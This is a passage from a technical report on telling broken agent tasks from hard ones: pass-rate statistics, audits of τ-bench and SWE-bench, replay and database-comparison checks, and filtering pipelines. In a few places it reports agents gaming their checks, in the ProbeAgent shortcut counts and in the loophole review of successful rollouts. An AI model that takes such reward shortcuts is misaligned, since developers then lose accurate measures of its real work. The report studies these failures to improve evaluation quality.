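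An agent that replies briefly could therefore get a lower pass rate than an equally capable agent that repeats what it has done. Teja and colleagues also found that simulators made more mistakes as workflows grew longer, which would give long tasks more mixed results even if every blueprint were sound. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of failures on τ-bench, finds that the simulated customer typically drifts late in the conversation. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary customer-service tasks, since the instructions in the workflow experiment were long, averaging about 929 words.

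Omissions were the most common simulator error in *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents that query hospital records. Of the errors that led its researchers to repeat a conversation, 41.8% were omitted conditions, 19.5% were conversations the simulated user ended too early, and 15.6% were actions the instruction didn't mention.

Many mixed results will reflect an inconsistent agent rather than an invalid task. Rabanser and colleagues treat variation between repeated runs as a property of the agent, and they found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly across 15 models. Longer requests give an agent more chances to make mistakes. In τ-bench's retail domain, Yao and colleagues found lower success on tasks that needed more changes to the database, partly because the agent forgot some of the customer's requests. An agent that forgets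 one of four requests in half of its conversations will have a pass rate of about 0.5 on a valid task.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing agent tasks, recommends checking tasks whose pass rate varies a lot between runs or changes sharply after a small hint. It advises reading the failed attempts to decide whether the task was hard or unfair, which is a better response to mixed success than deleting the task automatically.

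### When every rollout succeeds

Eight successes are good evidence that the task has no defects that make correct behaviour fail, at least with the chosen agent and simulator. They are no evidence against defects that let wrong behaviour pass, such as the pricing error in version C.

Yao and colleagues say that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but is not sufficient. In their example, an agent processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the final database correct.

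Some tasks also reward unfinished work. The most common problem in *ProbeAgent* was a shortcut that earned the reward without completing the intended task, which reviewers found in 565 of the 1,451 build rounds. In 323 rounds, the checker didn't test the requested outcome. Execution checks had missed the shortcuts because they tested only the reference solution and a run that did nothing. An agent that finds a shortcut may use it in every rollout.

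Reflection AI also warns about tasks that seem easy because the question gives away the answer. For its command-line tasks, it therefore had a model judge review the successful rollouts too, looking for exploited loopholes and for missing tools or other environment faults.

### Zero success as a detector

The probability that a task with zero success is invalid depends on the other tasks in the pool. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 blueprints, 200 are invalid and have a pass rate of 0. Of the 800 sound blueprints, 480 have a pass rate of 0.8, 240 have 0.3, and 80 have 0.05.

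All 200 invalid tasks will fail every rollout, but so will some of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the share of zero-success tasks that are invalid:

$$P(\text{invalid} \mid 0 \text{ of } n) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)f_n}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of invalid tasks in the whole pool, 0.2 in this case, and $f_n$ is the share of sound tasks that fail all $n$ rollouts. With eight rollouts, the expected number of sound tasks with no successes is

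$$480 \times 0.2^8 + 240 \times 0.7^8 + 80 \times 0.95^8 \approx 0 + 14 + 53 = 67$$

This makes $f_8$ equal to 67/800, or 0.084. Of the 267 tasks with no successes, 200 (75%) are invalid. The first row of the next table gives the result for other numbers of rollouts, and the remaining rows change one feature of the pool at a time.

| Pool and agent | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
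|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described, 20% invalid | 62% | 75% | 85% | 98.5% |
| 5% invalid | 25% | 39% | 54% | 93% |
| 40% invalid | 81% | 89% | 94% | 99.4% |
| Weaker agent: sound tasks at 0.3, 0.05 and 0.01 | 34% | 43% | 53% | 80% |
| Stronger agent: sound tasks at 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3 | 90% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the original pool, the number of sound tasks with no successes falls from 124 after four rollouts to 36 after 16 and 3 after 64. Almost all of the 36 come from the hardest group, so deleting every flagged task after 16 rollouts would remove about 35 of the pool's 80 hardest sound tasks.

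More rollouts help only because the hardest sound tasks have a pass rate of 0.05. If the agent could never solve them, all 80 would stay in the zero-success group however often it tried, and invalid tasks would still make up 200 of the 280 in that group, or 71%. Repeated rollouts therefore can't distinguish a broken task from a sound one that the agent can never solve.

If the checks before the rollouts remove most invalid blueprints, a larger share of the remaining zero-success tasks will be sound. As the second row shows, when 5% of the pool is invalid, a task that fails eight times in a row is still more likely to be sound than invalid. The same flagging rule may therefore become less accurate as the generator improves.

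Developers rarely know the share of invalid tasks in advance. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 annotations in a benchmark of questions about long documents. Zhang found the errors by auditing questions that one system had answered confidently but scored 0 on, so the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unmeasured, as he notes. Estimating $\pi$ requires inspecting a random sample of tasks, including ones that the agent solved.

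Zero success is better evidence that a task is invalid when the agent is stronger, because a stronger agent fails fewer valid tasks. In the example, four rollouts with the stronger agent give a higher invalid share than 16 with the original one, so the stronger agent would be the better choice even at three times the price per rollout. Zhang observed something similar with faulty answer keys. They lower a strong system's score by marking its correct answers wrong, but don't affect the score of a weak system that would get those questions wrong anyway. A stronger agent may also be less likely to repeat the blueprint's mistake, in which case more of the invalid tasks would fail every time.

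The invented pool makes filtering easier in one respect, because every invalid task has a pass rate of 0 and the filter catches them all. Suppose 50 of the 200 invalid tasks instead had a pass rate of 0.45, like version B. With eight rollouts, the zero-success rule would still find the other 150 but miss nearly all of these 50.

Flagging mixed results of three to five successes as well would catch about 35 of the 50 invalid tasks, but it would also flag 202 sound ones. Deleting every task in that range would therefore remove almost six sound tasks for each invalid one. A stronger agent would help here too, because its pass rate on most sound tasks would approach 1, while the pass rate on version B would stay at 0.5 even with a perfect agent.

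### Earlier methods for finding mislabelled data

Test designers used patterns of right and wrong answers to find bad questions long before language models existed. In classical item analysis, people who do well on a whole test should do better than others on each question. If strong candidates get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the question may have a wrong answer key or misleading wording.

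In machine learning, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) instead sorted examples by a model's behaviour during training (*Dataset Cartography*). They trained a text classifier and recorded the probability it gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They called examples easy to learn if this probability stayed high, hard to learn if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it fluctuated. These groups roughly correspond to full, zero and mixed success.

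To compare the two measures as error detectors, Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1% of the examples in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense reasoning problems. A detector that used only the average probability identified the changed labels perfectly, with an F1 score of 100%, while one that used only the fluctuation scored 70%. The test was favourable because they had changed the labels of easy examples. They also applied the first detector to the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. In that sample, 67% of the examples the detector had marked as errors were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. As in the invented pool, consistent failure was a much better sign of an error than inconsistency.

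More recent work has applied item analysis to language models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions on which success correlated poorly with success on the rest of the benchmark. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found flaws in up to 84% of them, depending on the benchmark. The method needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, whereas repeated rollouts need only one agent. Repeated rollouts also cover questions that every model fails. Item analysis can't, because scores on such a question don't vary, so their correlation with other scores is undefined.

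*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used expert review to examine questions that almost every model failed. After testing 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, it mixed the 20 questions with the fewest correct answers with the 20 that had the most, and reviewers saw all 40 without being told which were which. The paper lists genuine difficulty, ambiguous wording, a defensible alternative answer and a faulty answer key as possible reasons for near-universal failure. The blind mixing is worth copying because reviewers who know that every model failed a task may be quicker to call it broken.

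*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranks models from weakest to strongest and flags questions whose results don't fit that order. The number of flags depends heavily on the models chosen. On one benchmark, the method flagged 3.79% of questions when the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.13% when they came from a mixture of families.

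## How often flagged tasks prove to be broken

Yao and colleagues made early use of repeated rollouts as a filter in a 40-run check of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The check took over 4,600 conversations, and they inspected every task that GPT-4 Turbo rarely or never solved. They describe this check only for the retail domain, so the airline tasks may never have gone through it.

The check was a step in building the benchmark. To measure how well such a check works, people have to review both flagged and unflagged tasks and count the faulty ones in each group. For coding tasks, OpenAI has done this with only the flagged ones. A later team reviewed every τ-bench task, regardless of its results.

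### What later audits found in τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) mainly describe a safeguard that makes agents confirm risky actions with the customer. They noticed that faulty tasks were lowering the scores, so they checked both τ-bench domains by hand and listed corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. Princeton's count of 24 faulty airline tasks comes from this review, as Rabanser and colleagues explain, so it isn't independent confirmation.

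The team didn't select tasks by their results, so 48% and 16% are estimates of the fault rate in each domain as a whole, not among the zero-success tasks.

Some of the corrections fix errors that could not have made correct work fail. Two of the retail corrections only replace a lookup or remove a calculation, and five only allow the same changes in a different order. None of these seven affects the final database. At least two airline corrections are equally harmless. That leaves at most 11 retail tasks (10%) and 22 airline tasks (44%) in which the faulty reference actions could have changed a score. Cuadron and colleagues' regression also suggests that lookups have little effect on success. Each extra or missing write call lowered an agent's odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the agent and domain, while each extra or missing lookup lowered them by at most 19%.

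Most of the remaining corrections fix the kinds of defect described earlier. Three retail references exchanged an item for itself, although the policy requires a different option. Airline references charged for bags that should have been free, booked the wrong passengers, or charged the wrong gift card when the customer asked to use the one with the smallest balance first. Three airline tasks accepted only one of several valid outcomes, such as a booking with no bags when one with three free bags was also correct.

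Vague instructions were even more common. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 airline instructions and 53 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one example, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. This is close to version B of Ana's booking. Princeton's cleaned airline set removes 24 tasks. Even if all 24 were among the 31 with vague instructions, at least seven of the 26 remaining tasks had original instructions that Cuadron and colleagues considered too vague.

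Some of the corrections are debatable. Two remove a certificate for a delayed flight because Cuadron and colleagues read the policy as requiring the customer to change or cancel the reservation first, but Cao considers that clause ambiguous. Another adds a cancellation because the customer claims it was approved in an earlier phone call, though a dishonest customer could make the same claim.

In five airline tasks, the reviewers removed a cancellation from the reference actions, mostly because the agent should first check whether the customer is eligible or wants to go ahead. But the checker doesn't account for when a cancellation happens, so an agent that asks, gets a yes and cancels would fail the corrected task, unless the revised conversation leads the customer to decide against it. A different team reviewing the same 50 tasks could easily get a count other than 24.

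Retail's lower fault rate may be due to the 40-run check removing some faulty tasks, but there are other possible explanations, such as the airline tools' weaker enforcement of the policy. Some faulty retail tasks remained after the check. For each one, either GPT-4 Turbo succeeded often enough that the task wasn't flagged, or someone inspected the task and left the fault in place.

According to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench kept the airline and retail domains without correcting these faults. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, included repairs in τ³-bench in March 2026. It credits many of them to outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and to community contributions, including several from Anthropic. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, lists more than 75 task fixes. This number is hard to turn into a fault rate because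 people are more likely to investigate a task that their own agent keeps failing, so contributed fixes probably over-represent faults that cause failures.

### Agents' scores before and after the corrections

Cuadron and colleagues tested three agents on the original tasks and on their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. These are the average success rates over three runs, without their safeguard:

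| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-5 had the lowest of the three airline scores on the original tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. This fits Zhang's observation that faulty answer keys lower strong systems' scores the most. GPT-5's gain of 33.6 percentage points also comes partly from the corrected version's more detailed instructions, which make the tasks easier. In retail, Qwen3's gain of 2.6 points and GPT-5's gain of 4.3 are small enough to be chance with only three runs.

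Princeton removed the 24 faulty airline tasks instead of rewriting them, which leaves the other 26 unchanged. On the leaderboard that Princeton keeps for all 50 tasks, 13 agents have an average accuracy of 44.4%. On the Princeton leaderboard for the remaining 26, the average is 62.0%. If the 13 agents are the same, their average accuracy on the 24 faulty tasks follows from the two figures:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.444 - 26 \times 0.620}{24} \approx 0.25$$

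Agents passed faulty tasks about a quarter of the time. Faulty tasks make up 48% of the original set and account for about 64% of the failed rollouts, so a single failure is only weak evidence that a task is faulty.

Rabanser and colleagues report that removing the faulty tasks didn't reliably improve consistency across agents. Average outcome consistency, which is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or always fails, was 0.52 on both leaderboards. Calibration, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, did improve. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves the task looks overconfident.

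Average consistency is 0.52 with and without the faulty tasks, so it must also be about 0.52 for the faulty tasks alone. Princeton's protocol runs each task five times, so the lowest possible consistency for a task is 0.04, which occurs when two or three runs succeed. For the average to be as low as 0.52, at least about half of the pairings of an agent with a faulty task must have produced both successes and failures. In each of those pairings, a rule that flags only tasks with no successes would have missed the fault from that agent's five runs.

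### Audits of flagged coding tasks

Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty. The best measurements come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Each task gives an agent a problem report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the agent's code change is correct. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and used the results to select 500 for a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified.

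That set still had many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault that an engineer reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%:

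| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of the solution that the description doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One task with narrow tests is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so the tests would stop with an error on a correct solution that uses another name. One task with wide tests comes from a single change that fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The description covers only one of the problems but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair correctly and still failed.

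The 59% precision applies to a broad flag that includes every task o3 didn't solve consistently. OpenAI doesn't say what success rate it counted as consistent, and it doesn't separate the tasks o3 never solved from the ones it solved sometimes. Precision was probably higher for the tasks o3 never solved, given the evidence on consistent failure in the previous section, but these figures can't confirm it.

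The engineers found no material fault in the other 56 tasks. Deleting every task that o3 did not solve consistently would have removed these 56 too, which make up 11% of the benchmark and probably include many of its hardest valid tasks.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic coding tasks, 731 of which are public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. Because the filter used much more information than a count of successes, its precision isn't a direct estimate of how precise a filter using only pass rates would be.

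The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task in several independent passes. They could run the tests and search nearby files, which helps distinguish a missing requirement from one that a programmer could reasonably infer. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks.

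In the other review, five trained software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken.

On the same 286 tasks, precision is therefore 70% according to the agent review and 87% according to the engineers. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent review in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, which leaves out 37 of the flagged ones. Perhaps a task had to reach a minimum severity to count, or the engineers split their votes among several kinds of fault.

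The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so if they tended to call tasks broken in general, no one would have noticed. *BioEVAL* avoids this problem by mixing suspicious and unsuspicious questions without telling reviewers which were which.

Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automated quality checks for coding tasks, describes two common errors in existing human labels. Some annotators accepted task descriptions that leave essential information behind an external link that the model can't open. Others accepted tests that require an exact error message that isn't in the description. Both errors label faulty tasks as valid, so precision measured against such labels would be too low.

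High fault rates also appear in benchmarks that OpenAI didn't audit. Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of 89 command-line tasks, fixed 28 of them in version 2.1. The largest improvement in its comparison was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. As with τ-bench, the 28 fixes give a minimum fault rate for the whole set, 31%, not the precision of a filter.

### Why recall remains unknown

A filter can have high precision and still miss most of the faulty tasks. Recall measures how many it catches:

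$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{faulty flagged tasks}}{\text{all flagged tasks}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{faulty flagged tasks}}{\text{all faulty tasks}}$$

OpenAI's audits provide the numerator and the number of flagged tasks, but not the total number of faulty tasks. The engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified or the other 445 in SWE-Bench Pro in the same way. Recall therefore depends on a fault rate that nobody measured. The next table shows what it would be under different assumptions, using the engineers' count for SWE-Bench Pro:

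| Assumed fault rate among unflagged tasks | Recall, SWE-bench Verified | Recall, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 97% |
| 5% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 69% | 85% |
| 20% | 53% | 74% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. That figure lies between its two counts, 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, so it effectively assumes that every unflagged task is sound. If the reviewers' judgments are right, the estimate is closer to a minimum.

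A filter that relied on failures alone would have had lower recall on SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, so the model with that rate failed 144 of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of those. If the agent review's count of 200 is used instead, it must have passed at least 56. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, because incomplete work can satisfy them. A strong model can also pass a task with unfair tests if it already knows the solution, which is how OpenAI explains some of GPT-5.2's successes on 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

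Estimating recall requires reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks, preferably mixed with flagged ones so that reviewers don't know which are which. The sample can be fairly small. Suppose engineers had reviewed 60 of the 362 unflagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found no faults. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate would be 4.9%, so at most 18 faulty tasks would remain and recall would be at least 82%. If they had found six faults, the 95% interval for the fault rate would be about 4% to 21%, and recall would be between 52% and 86%. Even from that wide range, a developer could tell whether the filter misses a few faulty tasks or about half of them.

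Cuadron and colleagues' review makes a similar measurement possible for customer service, because it covers both the tasks that agents solve and the tasks they fail. One could run each original airline task 40 times, flag those with no successes, and compare the flags with the 24 corrections to estimate both precision and recall. Before the comparison, someone would have to set aside the corrections that can't affect a score and settle the debatable ones. The estimates would be rough, since there are only 50 tasks.

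These are still tasks that people checked by hand before release. For the generated tasks in τ-Emotion-Bench, Singh and colleagues' reviewers corrected 101 reference solutions, or 11% of the tasks that passed screening. This answers only part of the question, because measuring the screening's precision would require a similar review of the tasks it rejected.

The coding figures are a poor substitute, and it isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate a filter's precision. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, 60% of the faults were narrow tests, written by programmers who had one particular solution in mind. Such faults should be rarer in customer-service tasks, where the checker compares only end results, and that would lower precision. But three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, whereas nobody has reviewed a freshly generated blueprint. A larger share of the generated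 tasks is therefore probably faulty, which would raise precision.

A developer can measure how often flagged tasks are broken by reviewing a random sample of the tasks their own pipeline flags. A sample of 50 would estimate this precision to within about 14 percentage points. Reviewing another 50 sampled from the unflagged tasks would give a first estimate of how many broken tasks the filter misses.

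## Telling a broken task from a hard one

A task that has failed eight rollouts in a row may be broken or just hard, and running the same agent eight more times will seldom show which. Looking at what the failed rollouts did to the database, or rerunning the task with one condition changed, is more useful. Checks that need no new conversation should come first, because they take almost no time or compute and some of them can settle the question.

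### Replaying the reference actions

The check that takes the least compute runs the reference actions on a fresh database, then passes the result and a message containing the expected outputs to the checker. It uses no language model, so if a call raises an error or the checker returns 0, the fault is in the blueprint, the tools or the checker rather than the agent's ability.

Running the actions twice also shows whether the environment is deterministic. If a booking tool stamps the current time on each reservation, two identical bookings produce different databases, and correct rollouts fail. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, a pipeline that makes training tasks for agents that operate a personal computer. WildAWM keeps a simulated computer only if two independent replays of the setup produce the same state. It also scores an attempt in which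 the agent does nothing, and rejects the task unless the score is 0.

A successful replay of the reference actions is, on its own, only weak evidence that a task is valid, because τ-bench creates the target database by running those same actions. A deterministic replay therefore always matches the target, even in version C.

Replaying a solution can detect more errors when the tools enforce more rules. In *AgentSkiller*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) have one model write the policy and another turn its conditions into assertions in the tool code, so a replay also tests the solution against the policy. Their pipeline sorts failed replays into policy violations, which call for repairs to the recorded solution; invalid entity data, which calls for repairs to the chosen database records; and bugs in the server that runs the tools, which call for repairs to the tool code. They don't report how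 many failures fell into each class.

A replay supports the claim that the surviving tasks are "100% executable", but not the claim that they are "bug-free". If the model that wrote the tools misread the bag allowance, the tool would accept the wrong booking and the replay would still succeed.

### Comparing the final databases

The failed rollouts have already produced evidence, provided that the pipeline saved their final databases. To compare them:

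1. List what each rollout changed relative to the starting database.
2. Remove values that differ for irrelevant reasons, such as generated reservation numbers and timestamps. Sun and colleagues compare records by content instead of by ID for this reason.
3. Group identical lists of changes and count the rollouts in each group. Include any successful rollouts.
4. Do the same for the amounts and facts that the agent told the customer, since a rollout can leave the right database and still fail on an expected output.

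If several rollouts produce the same database and it differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong, as with the pricing error in version C. If two different databases keep recurring, that suggests the task is ambiguous, as with the two cards in version B. If the databases differ in many ways, that suggests the task is hard. For example, one rollout might book the wrong flight, another might add insurance and a third might leave out a bag.

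Rollouts that leave the database unchanged need separate treatment, because the agent may have lacked a user ID, refused an impossible request or reached the turn limit. The last few messages usually show which of these happened.

These interpretations are inferred from how the defects work, not measured, and they can be wrong when agents share a mistake. Suppose the policy gives gold members a second free bag, and Ana's profile lists her as a gold member. The reference correctly charges for one of her three bags. An agent that never checks her membership charges for two every time. The databases look exactly as they do in version C, but here the reference is right and the task is valid.

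Failed rollouts on a hard task are more likely to share a mistake when the agent's errors are concentrated. If one mistake accounts for 30% of the failures, the chance that at least six of eight failed rollouts share it is about 1%. If it accounts for 70%, the chance is 55%. Tasks built around a single trap in the policy will often resemble the 70% case, and they are valuable for training.

Whether the agents or the reference is right therefore depends on the policy, not on how many agents agree. One fair way to check is to give a reviewer the instruction, the policy, the relevant records and both final databases, without revealing which one is the reference. If the policy permits only the database the agents repeatedly produced, the reference is wrong. If it permits both, the task is ambiguous.

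### Rerunning with one condition changed

The easiest condition to change is the agent. In the invented pool of 1,000 blueprints, 200 of the 267 tasks with no successes were invalid. If the stronger agent from that example attempted only these 267 tasks, four times each, it would fail every attempt on about 13 of the 67 sound tasks. The invalid share of the tasks still without a success would then rise from 75% to 94%. This would take 1,068 extra rollouts, compared with 4,000 for running the stronger agent four times on the whole pool.

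Testing with a model from another family guards against treating a task as broken because of a mistake peculiar to the first model. Wang and colleagues tested their 341 finished tasks with 18 agents, made by running three open-weight models in six different agent programs. Together these agents solved over 95% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, in the same six programs, solved the rest. Without Claude's runs, up to 17 solvable tasks would have looked impossible because all 18 agents had failed them.

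If a new agent succeeds, its transcript still needs a quick look, because the agent may have made the same error as the reference instead of solving the task properly.

Sometimes an agent fails a task because the environment is large. *ProgAgent* (Li, He et al., 2026) built each task at four sizes, roughly doubling the data at each step while keeping the instruction, underlying logic and tool definitions the same. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called the tools one at a time, its pass@8 fell from 0.95 at the smallest size to 0.42 at the largest, where 58% of tasks had no successes in eight rollouts. When the model instead wrote short programs that called the tools and kept the intermediate results out of its context, pass@8 stayed above 0.90 at every size.

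The comparison may overstate how well the programs do, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had solved with them. It still shows how easily a valid task can produce eight failures. If the generator can build a smaller database, rerunning the task on it is a good test, because a task that is only laborious should become solvable, while one with a wrong reference will fail at any size.

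The next change removes the user simulator and gives the agent the customer's whole instruction at the start. Many policies require consent before a write call, so the prompt should add that the customer agrees to any action that fits the instruction. If the agent now succeeds, the reference and the checker probably work, and the earlier failures arose in the conversation. Either the simulated customer withheld or changed something, or the agent failed to ask. If the agent still fails, simulator drift can't be the whole explanation.

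This test doesn't detect every faulty instruction by itself. If the instruction lacks Ana's user ID, showing it to the agent doesn't help. The test also makes the task easier, since the agent no longer has to draw out the request and remember it, so its results shouldn't count towards the pass rate. As with the comparison of databases, these conclusions come from reasoning about what the change removes.

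The last rerun gives the agent a hint. In WildAWM, three of the six rollouts for each task include one. A separate model call writes the hint from the task's internal rationale, so the agent still has to work out the actions. Hints raised the success rate from 21.3% to 45.6%. In one published example, all three rollouts without hints failed, but one of the three with hints succeeded, which showed that the task was solvable.

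Showing the agent the reference actions is a stronger hint but a weaker test of the blueprint, because an agent that copies a wrong reference still passes. In version C, such an agent undercharges Ana and scores 1. A failure is more informative than a pass, especially if the agent objects that the policy forbids the recorded action.

If an agent completes a task only when its prompt includes the reference actions, a reviewer should trace every argument in those actions to the instruction, the database or the policy. For example, if the reference booking uses a particular credit card but the user was never told to use it, the instruction is missing a detail. If every argument has a source, the task is probably hard rather than broken.

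### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts takes the most time, but it can show why a run failed, while the other checks only show where. A useful starting point is the first write call that differs from the reference, or the point where the agent gave up. The reviewer can then check whether the agent had the facts it needed, whether the policy allowed its action, and whether the customer had said anything that contradicts the instruction.

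A language model can do a first reading of the rollouts. In *Meta-Task*, a pipeline for command-line tasks, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) have a model review whole rollouts instead of task files. They argue that a reviewer that sees only the files raises false alarms and misses real faults, but they don't report measurements comparing the two. Of 14,040 rollouts, 5,004 passed the tests. The review removed 1,783 of these because the task gave away the answer or the rollout was too short to teach much. They reviewed only successful rollouts, but if a task has no successes, the reviewer has to read failures.

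Access to the database also helps. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) audits questions that ask a model to write a database query. Its reviewer agent gets the question, the recorded query and the database structure, and runs test queries for up to 30 rounds before writing a report. It looks for queries that don't match the question, the data or the relevant domain knowledge, and for questions with several possible readings. One recorded query passes latitude and longitude to a map function in the wrong order but, like the undercharged booking, runs without an error.

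People confirmed 83% of the agent's objections on one benchmark and 89% on the other. The same design should work for customer-service tasks if the reviewer also gets the policy and the transcripts. The reviewer could then look up Ana's membership and calculate the bag fee itself, which the reviewers in APIGen-MT could not do.

### Pipelines that combine the checks

WildAWM combines more of these checks than most pipelines. Each task gets six rollouts, from a pool of 18 pairings of a model with an agent program. Three judges score every rollout: the task's own checker, a language model that reads the evidence, and an agent that inspects the computer before and after. A task has to pass five gates:

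- **Judge consistency:** the three judges agree on all six rollouts.
- **Initial unsatisfaction:** an attempt that does nothing scores 0.
- **Solvability:** at least one of the six rollouts succeeds.
- **Difficulty:** at least one of the three unhinted rollouts fails.
- **Counterfactual probe:** the agent judge is wrongly told that its verdict should be the opposite, and it keeps the original verdict after looking again.

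The probe addresses a weakness in model reviewers, which often change their answers when someone contradicts them. The pipeline accepted 53% of candidates, and 273 of the 341 accepted tasks were hard, meaning at most one unhinted rollout succeeded. Most revisions came from unsolved tasks (1.16 per task) and disagreements between judges (1.09 per task).

Wang and colleagues measured what each gate contributes by generating training data with one gate removed at a time and fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each version. The next table shows their three outside benchmarks separately from their own validation tasks, which may favour the full pipeline because they had passed all five gates.

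| Training data | Revisions per task at this gate | Average on three outside benchmarks | Score on validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.5 | 0.4 |
| All five gates | – | 35.3 | 21.6 |
| Without judge consistency | 1.09 | 28.8 | 3.8 |
| Without initial unsatisfaction | 0.05 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| Without solvability | 1.16 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Without difficulty | 0.39 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
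| Without counterfactual probe | 0.18 | 32.7 | 13.6 |

The full pipeline has the best average score, but not the best score on every benchmark. Removing the solvability gate raised the score on one web benchmark from 38.5 to 44.9, and removing the probe raised the score on a desktop benchmark from 17.2 to 24.1. The effect of the initial-unsatisfaction gate is also hard to explain, because the gate prompted only one revision for every 20 tasks. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these results, and each version needed newly generated tasks, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

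The solvability gate matters least on the outside benchmarks. This makes sense for fine-tuning because the training data contains only successful rollouts, so a task that no agent solves adds nothing to it. Judge consistency matters most, which is a reason to spend more effort verifying that the checker is correct than verifying that the task can be solved.

None of this evidence covers the simulated customer. The agents in WildAWM and ProgAgent get the whole request at the start, so these pipelines can't show how often the conversation causes a failure.

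Sun and colleagues do simulate a customer, but the yield they published is for conversations. They excluded 4,299 conversations, which they put at about 31.5% of the pool. The most common fault in these was a missing confirmation before a write call (30.5% of the recorded issues), followed by unnecessary tool calls (22.4%). Both are faults in the agent's conduct, so these figures don't show how many blueprints were wrong.

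An automated reviewer can also work without any rollouts. ExLabel, the system in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, reads a coding task's description, reference solution and tests. It first makes predictions for tasks that people have labelled. After each prediction, it compares its answer with the human label and stores a short lesson, such as that tests should not require an unstated error message. For a new task, ExLabel retrieves the three most relevant lessons.

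Using GPT-5.6 Luna, ExLabel had an F1 score of 79.4% at finding inadequate tests in Python tasks, compared with 12.7% without the stored lessons. F1 combines precision and recall. ExLabel also wrongly flagged 21.1% of the Python tasks with adequate tests. In seven other languages, its F1 score was only 40.0%, and it wrongly flagged 30.1% of the tasks with adequate tests.

The researchers then applied ExLabel to 5,000 automatically collected coding tasks, and it removed 3,276 of them. A model fine-tuned on the 1,087 successful rollouts from the remaining tasks solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% for a model trained on the 2,309 successful rollouts from all 5,000. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged the tasks without lessons, the resulting model solved 51.0%, which is worse than with no filtering.

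This is good evidence that removing faulty tasks can outweigh the loss of data. But ExLabel learned partly from labelled SWE-bench tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a selection from the same benchmark, so the filter may favour training tasks that resemble the test. The filter also deleted sound tasks, about 460 of them if the 21.1% error rate held for these tasks and every task it kept was sound.

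### Repairing or deleting the task

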